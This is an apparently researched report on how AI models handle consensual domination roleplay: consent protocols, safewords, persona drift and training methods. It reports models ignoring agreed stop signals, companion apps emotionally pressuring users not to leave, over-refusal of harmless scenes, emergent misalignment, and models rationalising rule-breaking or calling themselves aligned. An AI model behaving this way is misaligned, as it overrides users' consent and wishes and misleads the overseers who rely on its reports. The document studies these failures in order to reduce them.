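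Those rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers chose conversations that at least four of six models had already flagged as unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to misjudge. The definition of "control" also caused trouble because it included any demand that put the chatbot in a position of authority. A strict master would count as harmful even if the user had asked for one. A provider that wants good judgments has to tell the model to consider what the user requested.

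Models can also go along with too much. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that companion chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of users' sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. An automated tool did the labelling, so some of this was presumably harmless fiction. Still, the finding suggests that a companion left to its own judgment will often follow the user's lead.

A model that is unsure whether a user is truly distressed should usually ask instead of refusing, because most of the users it flags may be fine. For example, if 200 users in 10,000 scenes are truly distressed, a model that detects 90% of them will flag 180. If it also wrongly flags 9% of the other 9,800, the rate Ren and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harmless conversations, it will flag another 882 people. Only about one in six of the flagged users would then be distressed. Refusing them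 all would needlessly spoil 882 scenes, while asking them all would take those 882 users a few seconds each.

A provider should use bright-line rules where one mistake could be terrible and there are few good exceptions, as with sexual content involving minors, sexual scenes about real people, plans to hurt someone, and orders that endanger the user's health. Judgment is better for insults, plot, tone and most signs of distress. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs case law. Reviewers could build similar case law here by recording how they decided difficult requests, so that similar requests later get the same answer.

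### A sample clause

A provider could put most of this into a short clause in its model specification:

> Play dominating, cruel or frightening characters for adults who ask, within the product's content settings. Never write sexual content involving anyone who is or may be under 18. Do not sexualise or degrade real people other than the user, or help anyone plan, threaten or rehearse harm to a real person. Characters must not direct the user's food, sleep, medication, body, money or relationships outside the chat, or praise the user for harming themselves. If the user may be distressed, abused or seeking punishment, pause the scene and ask out of character. If any of these seems likely, decline the scene, stay in the conversation and offer support. Never shame the user for asking.

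OpenAI's test for a good rule is that one reader can apply it to a realistic request and another can tell whether the answer follows the rule. The clause passes this test for the captivity novel and the named ex-partner. It is less clear about the study coach, because readers might disagree about whether reminding a student of his own bedtime counts as directing his sleep. The provider should settle this with a worked example beside the clause, in which the coach may repeat the student's bedtime but may not set a later one.

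## Running a scene: agreed limits, check-ins and stopping

Once a model has accepted a request for power-imbalance roleplay, it can run the scene using a protocol borrowed mostly from kink communities and tabletop games. Researchers have tested a few of its parts on chatbots, but the complete protocol is only a proposal.

The full procedure of agreed limits, check-ins and a safeword suits longer scenes in which the model plays the dominant character and a real person reads every threat. Not every request needs all of this. A birthday roast, for example, is over in a minute and doesn't need a safeword.

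### Before the story starts

If a woman on an adult companion app asks to play a spy captured by a warlord, the model should answer as itself and send one message with a few short questions. It should ask what she wants from the scene, whether there is anything that must never come up or anything to go easy on, and how long she wants to play. It should also tell her how to stop. Plain wording works better than "hard limit" and "soft limit".

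The product then turns her answers into a short record.

| Entry | In this scene | Changes once the scene has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | Threats, shouting, insults about the spy's competence and loyalty | She can narrow this at once, or widen it out of character |
| Hard limits | Choking, any mention of her real family | She can add one at once, but removing one waits until afterwards |
| Soft limits | A blindfold, if the warlord keeps talking | Same as hard limits |
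| Stop signal | A button, the word "stapler" or any plain request | Nobody can switch it off |
| Length | 60 messages | She can extend it when the time comes |

Tightening a limit is easier than loosening one because people sometimes agree to things during an intense scene that they later regret. The agreed length gives the user a natural point to leave.

The product should keep the record outside the conversation and send it to the model with every reply. Some apps already have a crude version of this. Character.AI users can mute words they don't want the AI to use, according to a guide by the phone company Vodafone. But muting "choke" won't prevent a sentence about hands closing around the spy's throat. A second model could check each draft reply against the record before the user sees it, which would add a short delay.

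The user and the model also need a way to talk outside the story. A separate text box is clearest. In a plain chat window they can use double brackets, as many roleplayers do, though the model should still recognize when a user steps out of the story without them.

### Staying within the invitation

The model shouldn't introduce a kind of cruelty or sexual content that the user hasn't invited. The warlord may produce a traitor or a forged letter, because those are plot, but he may not move from mocking her spying to mocking her body, or from threats to sex, unless she introduces the change first or agrees to it out of character. The model should compare each reply with the record rather than the previous message, because a scene can become much crueller through steps that each look small.

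If the user steers away from something, the model should drop it for the rest of the scene. Otherwise it may keep returning to the subject until the user gives in or leaves.

Escalation can also be bad storytelling. One Character.AI user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues wanted a character who would fall in love slowly, but she proposed after one compliment. Many users of that platform wanted more sexual content, so the rule should govern who takes the next step, not how far the scene can go. Someone who likes surprises can ask for them in advance and list the exceptions.

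### When "no" may be a line in the story

A user playing a captive will say no constantly, and a line like "No, please, I don't know anything" may be what she came to write. Stopping at every no would make the scene impossible, but a model that never stopped would repeat the failure that Namvarpour and colleagues found in Replika.

An agreed signal such as "stapler" solves much of this, but people forget codes, particularly when they're upset, and may type "no stop" instead.

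Some features of a message help to distinguish a character's refusal from the user's real withdrawal. A character's refusal often comes in quotation marks or alongside an action, and gives the warlord something to respond to. A real withdrawal is more likely to be short and flat, to address the model instead of the warlord, or to mention something outside the story, such as the time or how the user feels. These are sensible guesses, but they fail when the user has written short, unquoted lines all evening.

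When a message could come from either the user or her character, the model should pause the action and ask out of character, "Was that you or the spy?" It can't ask as the warlord, because an interrogator might also say "Do you want me to stop?" If she answers that it was the spy, the model resumes the story from the line before. If she doesn't answer, the story stays paused.

Some users will ask the model to ignore every stop signal, as in what kink communities call consensual non-consent. The model can agree that the warlord will ignore the spy's pleas, but it shouldn't agree to ignore the user's own stop signals, because it can't see her and has no other dependable way to learn that something is wrong.

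### Why stopping outranks the character

A character's creator and the operator write their instructions before the user has agreed to anything, and neither can consent for her. Operators have a good reason to tell a model never to break character, since breaking character can ruin a story. But in an order of authority like OpenAI's, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, so a model that applied the order literally could continue the scene after the user says "stop". The provider should therefore rank the stop rule above any operator instruction. The operator could still design the stop button and word the message that appears when the scene pauses.

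Some models put the character first. In *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), three models played Lord Malachar the Undying, an undead king in a dark fantasy game. Their instructions required them to respect the safeword "lantern", plain requests to stop and signs of real distress, but also forbade breaking character and ended with an order to stay in character at all times. GPT-5-mini played the users and graded the replies in up to 240 conversations per model, each with at most eight turns.

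| Model | Clear failure to respect a safety signal | Clear or partial failure | Clear break of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 58.0% | 85.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.4% | 83.5% | 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.8% | 35.7% | 73.0% |

Clear failures included carrying on with intense content, mocking the player for setting a boundary, and treating the safeword as a weakness to exploit in the story. A model partly failed if it said "okay" but became no gentler, or if it lectured on policy when a short pause would have been enough.

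Claude Haiku's 73.0% looks worse than it is, because the rules forbade any admission that this was a game, and its breaches were concentrated where players stepped outside the story or tried to control it from outside. Players who do that usually want an out-of-character answer, so a better protocol would count some of these replies as correct. Still, Haiku clearly abandoned the villain's menace in 27.0% of conversations, which would disappoint users who had asked for a villain.

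These rates don't predict how often ordinary scenes fail, because the researchers searched for situations likely to cause trouble, simulated the players, and ran the models with minimal reasoning. On clear failures in this role, the grader agreed with human raters 86.1% of the time. The results still show that a model can fail to act on a safeword it has been given.

A product shouldn't rely on the model to detect the agreed stop signal. Ordinary software can detect a button press or an exact word and halt the scene before the model writes anything. The word shouldn't be one that will come up in the story. For example, "lantern" is a poor choice for a game with dungeons.

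### After the stop

If the user types "I'm not enjoying this" instead of the agreed safeword, "stapler", she has still stopped the scene. The model shouldn't ask her to use the safeword or explain herself, and it shouldn't write a last line for the warlord. It might write, "I've stopped the scene. We can leave it there, change something or talk about something else."

Ghate and colleagues' criteria let a model stay lightly in character while it pauses a scene. This works when the user asks to ease off. For example, a model playing a warlord can have him called away to a council of war. Staying in character is a mistake when the user asks to stop entirely, because a reply like "Very well, mortal, you may rest" leaves the user unsure whether the model has registered the request.

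The model then returns to ordinary conversation, as it should when a scene ends on schedule. It drops the warlord's voice, asks the user once how the scene was, and offers to update the record of agreed limits. After a scene of personal insults, it should say plainly that they were the character's lines and not its opinion of her. If she is upset, the model talks with her about that and does not resume the scene that day. Otherwise, the scene restarts only if she brings it up and agrees out of character. If a user says she is under 18, any sexual scene ends permanently.

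### Pausing on a guess

No list can contain every way of saying "I want to stop", so a product would probably add a classifier that reads each message and pauses the scene when the user seems to want to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user really wants to stop in 1% of messages, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

Of 10,000 messages, 100 are withdrawals, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900 messages. About one in three of the resulting 293 pauses is warranted.

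Two needless pauses for each useful one may still be acceptable, because missing a withdrawal does much more harm than pausing needlessly. A needless pause makes the user tap once and lose some suspense, about once every 50 messages. When the detector misses a withdrawal, a captor keeps threatening someone who has asked him to stop. With two needless pauses per useful one, the detector is worth having if ignoring a withdrawal is more than about twice as bad as pausing needlessly, and most people would surely consider it much worse than that.

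A stricter detector might flag only 1% of ordinary messages but catch 85% of withdrawals. It would cause 99 fewer needless pauses but miss ten more withdrawals. That seems a bad trade-off for a frightening scene, though it might be reasonable for a roleplay with a rude chess critic.

The result depends heavily on how common withdrawals are, and 1% is probably too high. At that rate, about 40% of 50-message scenes would contain at least one withdrawal if withdrawals were spread evenly. If only 0.1% of messages were withdrawals, about one pause in 22 would be warranted. A good stop button would lower the share further, because it would leave fewer withdrawals for the detector to find. The share of warranted pauses is therefore a poor measure of the whole system, and an operator should care more about how many withdrawals get past both the button and the detector.

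Some scenes will also set off more false alarms than others. A scene in which a captive pleads in every message may set off far more than most, and a user who keeps seeing the same question will learn to tap "continue" without reading it. The detector could adjust within a scene. If the user has twice confirmed that quoted pleas belong to the spy, it can let those pass and keep pausing on unquoted ones.

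### How often to check in

Check-ins are meant for a user who has stopped enjoying the scene and hasn't said so, because a detector can't help her. In a 60-message scene, checking in after every ten messages interrupts the story five times before the end. If she becomes unhappy at a random point, she waits about five messages on average for the next chance to say so. With a single check-in halfway through, she waits about 15.

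Check-ins at fixed intervals are clumsy because they interrupt calm passages as readily as tense ones. It is better for the AI to check in before the story moves into something new, or when the user's reply sounds upset. The question can appear beside the story with three buttons (carry on, ease off, stop), so the user doesn't have to write an answer.

If the model keeps asking a vague question like "Still okay?", users soon say yes automatically. A specific question, such as "Can he threaten her brother?", gets a more useful answer but gives away the plot. Users could choose beforehand which kind they prefer. Either way, the model should still ask about anything the agreed limits don't cover.

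One well-timed question may disturb a story less than a turn the user has to undo. One Character.AI user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues complained that an unwanted advance "sort of takes you out of the immersive experience".

### Lost limits and drifting characters

A model may follow a limit for ten messages but stop following it by the fiftieth. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and gradually stopped following constraints that users had set. One proposed explanation is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows.

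Models can also stop playing their assigned characters. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds, in which they played characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The models slowly went back to their default behaviour, although every conversation fitted within the amount of text they could process. A model can therefore stop following its instructions even when the system hasn't cut any old messages.

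When playing a character, the same models at first complied with harmful requests more often than they did without one, but they refused more of them as the conversation went on. A cruel character may be least cautious at the start and oddly polite by the end. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, quotes a user who wrote a summary every four messages to remind the chatbot that "you're not supposed to be nice to me rn". In about a tenth of the posts, users wanted to manage boundaries over content or privacy.

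Models can also drift away from their usual assistant character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity while they talked with an AI playing the user, in 100 conversations on each of several subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user was working through emotional problems. They had not been assigned a character, so this isn't direct evidence about models playing villains. It is still a concern, because distressed users most need the model to step out of the story and speak as itself.

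The obvious way to keep a model from losing track of the agreed limits is to give it the record of them each time it replies. The nearest test is *ContextEcho* (2026), which found drift in long programming sessions across 23 models from ten organisations. Condensing the earlier conversation didn't reliably reset the drift, but an anchoring prompt moved all 23 models back towards their usual manner. It is unknown whether a reminder works as well in a captivity scene, but including one takes little effort. Limiting a scene's length should help too, because each new scene then starts with a short conversation and a fresh copy of the limits.

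### Letting the user leave

Some companion apps make it hard to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested 200 goodbyes on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative: 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

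Chai, which allows nearly any content, had the lowest rate of the five. An app can evidently allow most stories without pressuring people much to stay, and a strict content policy doesn't prevent that pressure.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The AI responded with one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

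| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, though the average message counts in the table give nearly 16. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people kept writing after every kind of manipulative reply. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, 75.4% of participants said again that they wanted to leave. The experimenters told everyone when to say goodbye, so the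 absolute figures may not match ordinary use, but the comparison between replies is sound.

The hint is the hardest tactic to police because it kept people longest and did not make them more likely to quit the app. De Freitas says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing it. People who do notice a manipulative motive are less easily drawn in, according to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a research summary for a public webinar.

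One of the manipulative replies, "No, you're not going", said while grabbing someone's arm, is also what a captor would say in a captivity scene. The researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and some of those may have been designed as captors. The model can resolve most of this ambiguity by treating any message about leaving the app as coming from the user, not the character. The warlord can grab the spy when she says she is escaping through the window, but when the user says she is logging off, the model should say goodbye as itself, without a question or a cliffhanger.

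Many people leave without saying goodbye. In the first three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. When a user goes quiet, the product should pause the scene and leave her alone. A notification an hour later in which the warlord demands to know where she has gone would pressure her to return, and other people might see it on her phone.

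### Coming back the next day

Limits should last from one session to the next, but permission shouldn't. If the woman returns tomorrow, the product should still exclude choking and her family, but it shouldn't assume she wants to be shouted at again. She may be in a different mood, or someone else may be using her account. The model can show her the old record and ask whether she wants the same again, which takes a few seconds if she does.

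If consent to cruelty renews automatically, a user can drift into a standing arrangement she never chose. For example, an AI playing a warlord might greet her with an insult every evening because she enjoyed it once in March. A user who wants the story to continue can keep the plot, the names and the rivalries, and only has to confirm the cruelty again.

A list of sexual limits is very private, and a limit can reveal a bad experience even if the user never describes it. She should be able to read, correct and delete the list. If she deletes it, the model has to repeat the opening questions before the next scene.

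### Which parts have been tested

The evidence for the protocol is uneven, and none of it comes from a trial with adults who had asked for a domination scene.

| Part of the protocol | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A stop signal that overrides the character | Ghate and colleagues tested whether models obey one, with simulated players |
| A goodbye without pressure | De Freitas and colleagues tested it against five manipulative replies |
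| Repeating the limits with every reply | Indirect support from anchoring prompts in programming sessions |
| Opening questions, hard and soft limits | Long use between people, but no test with chatbots |
| Stop signals handled by separate software | A proposal, though exact matching is simple and dependable |
| The separate channel, the escalation rule and the timing of check-ins | Proposals |
| Permission that expires after each session | A proposal |

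An operator that can't build everything at once should start with the software stop, the repeated record and the plain goodbye. They are easy to build and hardly interrupt a scene that is going well. Check-ins need more care, because a badly timed one spoils the story and nobody yet knows how many a user will tolerate before ignoring them.

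## Training the behaviour

A clause in a model specification changes a model's behaviour only after the provider turns it into examples and trains the model on them. Even then, the model may learn a different lesson from the one the trainers intended. OpenAI says its models fall short of its Model Spec partly because a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in a new situation. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and no training set covers everything people ask for.

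### From a clause to examples

Under the sample clause, a character must not direct what the user eats outside the chat. A trainer could teach this with a pair of conversations. In the first, the user plays a servant who has burned the soup, and the strict master sends her to bed without supper. Only the character goes hungry, so the model should write the line and make it harsh. The second conversation is identical except that the user has mentioned she will really do whatever the master says tonight. The same line would now send a real person to bed hungry, so the model should have the master choose a punishment that stays within the fiction.

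The two conversations should differ only in that fact. If the second were also ruder or more explicit, the model might learn to respond to that difference instead. Trainers would need many such pairs, including some where the changed fact shouldn't affect the response.

| Shared opening | Changed fact | What the model should do differently |
|---|---|---|
| A master sends a servant to bed without supper | The user will obey his orders tonight | Make the punishment fictional |
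| A sneering critic reviews a chess game | The user has been calling herself worthless all evening | Leave the role and talk to her |
| A captive begs the warlord to stop | The user writes the plea out of character | End the scene |
| A besieged town starves | The town has a different name | Nothing |

Without pairs like the besieged town, a model could conclude that any mention of hunger is a warning sign.

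Trainers also need several graded replies to the same message. The scores below are invented and apply to the user who plans to obey.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master orders her to skip dinner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The master mocks her for wanting dinner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| The model refuses and lectures her | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The master turns mild and polite | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
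| The master makes the servant scrub the castle kitchen, and a short note outside the story leaves dinner to the user | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the trainers graded only the order and the lecture, the model would learn that lecturing is the best it can do.

Some training examples have to be long, because the right reply can change during a scene. A user might play the servant happily for 22 messages, then mention in brackets that she hasn't eaten since yesterday. The model should pause the scene and ask about it. Trainers should put the disclosure at a different point in each dialogue, so that the model doesn't learn to pause around message 23 whatever the user says, and they should include long scenes in which nothing goes wrong. They should also grade the replies after the pause, since a model could ask one kind question and then resume a scene in which its character denies her food.

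The best evidence for training on contrasting contexts comes from Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four small open-weight models on 1,000 examples of behaviour that was right in its setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex, then asked the models about similar choices between people. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6%–3.4% before this training to 29.2%–51.1% afterwards.

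In a similar experiment on privacy, adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding 50 examples from the setting where the behaviour was wrong returned the rate to its starting level. A model trained to be contemptuous in stories might likewise show some of that contempt in ordinary advice, and a small number of well-chosen examples might prevent it. But Bakman and colleagues didn't test roleplay, and their remedy works only if trainers know which setting is at risk.

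### The main training methods

In human preference training, people compare two replies and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The provider then trains the chat model to write replies that score highly. In the usual formula, if the reward model gives two replies the scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). The method suits qualities that are easier to recognise than define, such as whether a warlord is frightening. It is a poor way to teach the rule about food, because raters may prefer the more exciting reply.

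Anthropic's Constitutional AI relies more on written principles. A model drafts a reply, criticises it against the principles and rewrites it, and the provider trains on the rewritten reply. A model can also use the principles to choose between two replies, which replaces some of the human comparisons.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version of this training at Anthropic. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 would do things like blackmail someone in a fictional dilemma. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, while training on replies that also explained the reasons for the good conduct lowered it to about 3%. In another dataset, where users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, skipping the final rewrite against the constitution raised the rate from about 1% to 19%.

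These dilemmas are very different from a scene with a strict master, but they suggest that the training examples should include reasons. In the servant example, the reason is that a master may do anything to a fictional character but may not decide whether a real person eats.

A provider can also teach a model the reasons for the behaviour before training it on example conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing their specification. In one test, they then trained two models on identical examples of cheese preferences. The earlier documents had attributed these preferences to valuing affordable things for one model and American things for the other, and each model applied its own value to unrelated subjects. Roleplay examples that contain no orders for the user to follow in real life are just as ambiguous, because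 they could teach a model to respect the user's health or merely to avoid mentioning food.

On tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents, the documents and later examples together cut misaligned conduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Deliberative alignment, the comparison method, reached 48% and 14%. One model reinterpreted the rules as an excuse in 20% of cases with bare rules and 2% when the rules were explained. In roleplay, the obvious excuse is to attribute an order to the master the model is playing.

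In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI developed, trainers show a model the policy along with a request and record its reasoning and reply. A second model discards the replies that break the policy. The trainers then teach the model to produce the remaining reasoning and replies from the request alone, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy. Further training rewards good replies. The method suits a rule that depends on several facts, such as whether the scene is sexual, whether anyone in it is real and whether the user means to obey.

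*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) keeps most of this procedure but changes the reward. The model learns to answer fully, to give a partial answer within the rules, or to decline and suggest something else. Its reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, as in the table of graded replies, so an exciting but dangerous reply gets nothing and a useless refusal gets little. The helpfulness score also counts support for the user's underlying well-being, so a kind refusal to play someone who despises the user can score well.

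OpenAI had human reviewers compare two otherwise matched models, one trained this way and one trained to refuse, on 2,000 requests. They judged 90% of the first model's replies safe and 87% of the second's, and found the first more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. The reviewers saw only requests related to illegal behaviour, but automated graders also covered erotic requests, where safety mostly held steady or improved. For power-imbalance roleplay, the grader would need to read the whole scene to catch gradual escalation.

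A provider can combine these methods. Human preferences are most useful for teaching the character's voice, while written principles and reasoning over the policy are better for teaching the limits. The safe-completion reward suits scenes that are acceptable apart from one element. Some requests still need a refusal, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more constructive without changing when the model refuses.

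### Retraining a model to write what it used to avoid

OpenAI seems to have had trouble reversing its earlier training when it prepared its shelved adult mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that engineers struggled to make models that were built to avoid sexual content produce it reliably. When they trained the models on datasets containing sexual content, the models also wrote illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out.

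This account is second-hand and includes no error rates, and OpenAI hasn't published the experiments, but it is plausible. A model that has learned to avoid sex in general hasn't necessarily learned which sexual content is acceptable, and a large collection of erotica won't teach the difference if it mixes acceptable and unacceptable content. Pairs of explicit scenes, one permitted and one forbidden, would teach it more directly. Sexual material involving minors can't be included, so trainers should teach that limit through refusals to requests that don't contain the material.

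Models can also be too gentle in nonsexual scenes. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains. A provider that trains only against excessive cruelty should therefore expect its model to play villains too mildly, for example by having a warlord apologise. Its training examples need to penalise portrayals that are too mild as well as those that are dangerous.

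### What raters and engagement figures reward

Raters may disagree about a cruel scene because they have different tastes or different ideas of harm. One might mark down a humiliating line as badly written, another as abusive, and a third might like it. If raters split evenly between two replies, the reward model learns that neither is better. If 70% prefer savage insults to subtle ones, it scores the savage reply about 0.85 higher, and the chat model shifts towards savagery even for users who prefer subtlety.

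It would help to have people who enjoy this kind of fiction judge whether a scene is good, and have trained reviewers with access to the policy judge whether it breaks a rule. The human reviewers in OpenAI's safe-completion study worked without the policy, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this made their judgments more subjective. Such judgments are useful for learning what the public finds harmful, but less useful for teaching a specific rule. When trained reviewers still disagree, the policy writers should probably clarify the relevant clause before anyone trains on those labels.

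Engagement is a worse guide than either group. If the provider rewards a model for longer chats, and users write more when the warlord raises the stakes, the model will learn to raise them. It may also learn to make leaving difficult, since De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people typing even when they weren't enjoying themselves. OpenAI's Spec commits the company not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A roleplay provider could instead ask users the next day whether they are glad they played a scene, and reward the model when they say yes.

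Careful training won't necessarily protect a model from a bad reward later. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small model five written rules and then rewarded it for breaking the one against helping with harm. Halfway through this second stage, it gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests, compared with 82% for a copy that hadn't learned the rules, but by the end the two rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the rules on other requests, its rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

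An argument that the rules didn't apply also came before 92% of the harmful answers from the model that had learned the rules, compared with 34% of those from the other copy. An engagement reward would reinforce rule-breaking less directly, so the effect would probably be slower. But a provider that adds one after training a model to keep to limits should expect it to weaken those limits, and should test whether it has.

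### When bad behaviour spreads

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect first appeared in models trained to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with wrong advice in several fields. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training another model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

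Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training and found one pattern that was stronger in every misaligned model they examined. They named it the "toxic persona" because it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, and they associate it with toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Patterns linked to sarcasm and to conflict in fiction had similar effects.

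Playing a cruel captor presumably draws on some of the same patterns. That is harmless while the model is in the role, and a convincing villain may require it. But training on many such scenes could strengthen those patterns when the model speaks as itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct. A model needs that ability to drop the captor role when the user says stop.

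In Wang and colleagues' experiments, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice in the training data was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic pattern was already stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, before ordinary tests detected anything. About 120 examples of secure code brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%, so the damage seemed easy to repair.

Later work suggests that such repairs can be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data, even after 10,000 examples of good conduct. A model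 trained on a few badly chosen captivity scenes might therefore pass a general safety test and misbehave only when a conversation looks like captivity roleplay.

Telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is only roleplay doesn't fully contain it either. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a Hitler persona. It reduced misaligned answers on standard tests, but some harmless instructions with a similar form could still trigger them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to an invented word, but the behaviour also appeared under other cues. A label such as "fiction" is therefore not enough, and the training needs examples of the model speaking as itself before, during and after the scene.

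None of this shows that consensual cruelty has the same effect as bad advice. The bad-advice models learned to harm someone who had asked for help, whereas a model playing a requested captor gives the user what she asked for. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written text didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Novels about captors may therefore be safer training material than chats in which the assistant itself is cruel.

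Training data that isn't malicious can still lead a model to give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.88% of cases after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52% after training on scatological ones.

Nobody appears to have published a test of training data made from consensual domination or degradation scenes. The closest study, *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama-3-8B on dialogues from 95 characters, 21 of them villains. As the villains' share of the data rose from zero to half, the model became better at roleplay but scored worse on offensiveness and bias. The safety tests were multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that the model insulted anyone outside a story.

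In the same study, preference training raised the average roleplay score from 0.593 to 0.614 but lowered the safety score from 0.550 to 0.475. The researchers then had the model weigh safety more heavily when a user's question matched a villain's dangerous side, as when someone asks the Joker about bombs. This raised the roleplay score to 0.633 and the safety score to 0.649, so a provider doesn't always have to sacrifice one for the other.

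*Beware of Your Po!* (2025) found that training open-weight models for roleplay made them less likely to refuse harmful requests, whether they played Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, or Stephen Hawking. This suggests that villainous characters may not be the main problem.

Researchers could test whether training a model on cruel roleplay changes how it treats people who ask for ordinary help. They could train one copy on cruel scenes with agreed limits, a second on the same scenes without those limits, and a third on an equal amount of friendly roleplay, then compare how the copies respond to ordinary requests. They shouldn't rely on asking the copies whether they are safe, because Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some misaligned models described themselves as aligned.

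### The model, its instructions and the classifier

A provider doesn't have to put the whole rule into the model. Parts of it can go into the operator's instructions or a classifier.

| Where the rule sits | Best for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Judging what a line means to this user | Applies a learned habit in the wrong context, and is slow to correct |
| The operator's instructions | Product settings and the limits agreed for one scene | Loses influence in a long scene, or conflicts with another instruction |
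| An external classifier | Fixed limits that have to hold whatever the model does | Misreads fiction as danger, or misses harm in polite language |

An operator can turn off explicit scenes in an afternoon by changing the model's instructions, while retraining takes much longer. But Bakman and colleagues found that just telling a model to consider the context had mixed effects and sometimes made things worse. Including worked examples in the prompt removed nearly all the misplaced behaviour in most cases. An operator with a strict-master character should therefore include a few sample exchanges about food and sleep, as well as a sentence forbidding orders about them.

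Between instructions and full retraining, developers can also train small add-ons to a model. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained such add-ons on text about written principles. The add-ons held up better than prompts in long conversations, and operators can adjust their strength. Turning them up also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often, so the operators of a companion app and a homework helper might choose different settings.

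A classifier is useful partly because it can fail on different cases from the model. If the model breaks the food rule in 5% of risky scenes and the classifier catches 80% of those breaches, a breach reaches the user in only 1% of risky scenes. The benefit is smaller if both miss the same subtle cases, such as a master who praises the user for fasting. Classifiers work best where context can't excuse the content, as with child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting it.

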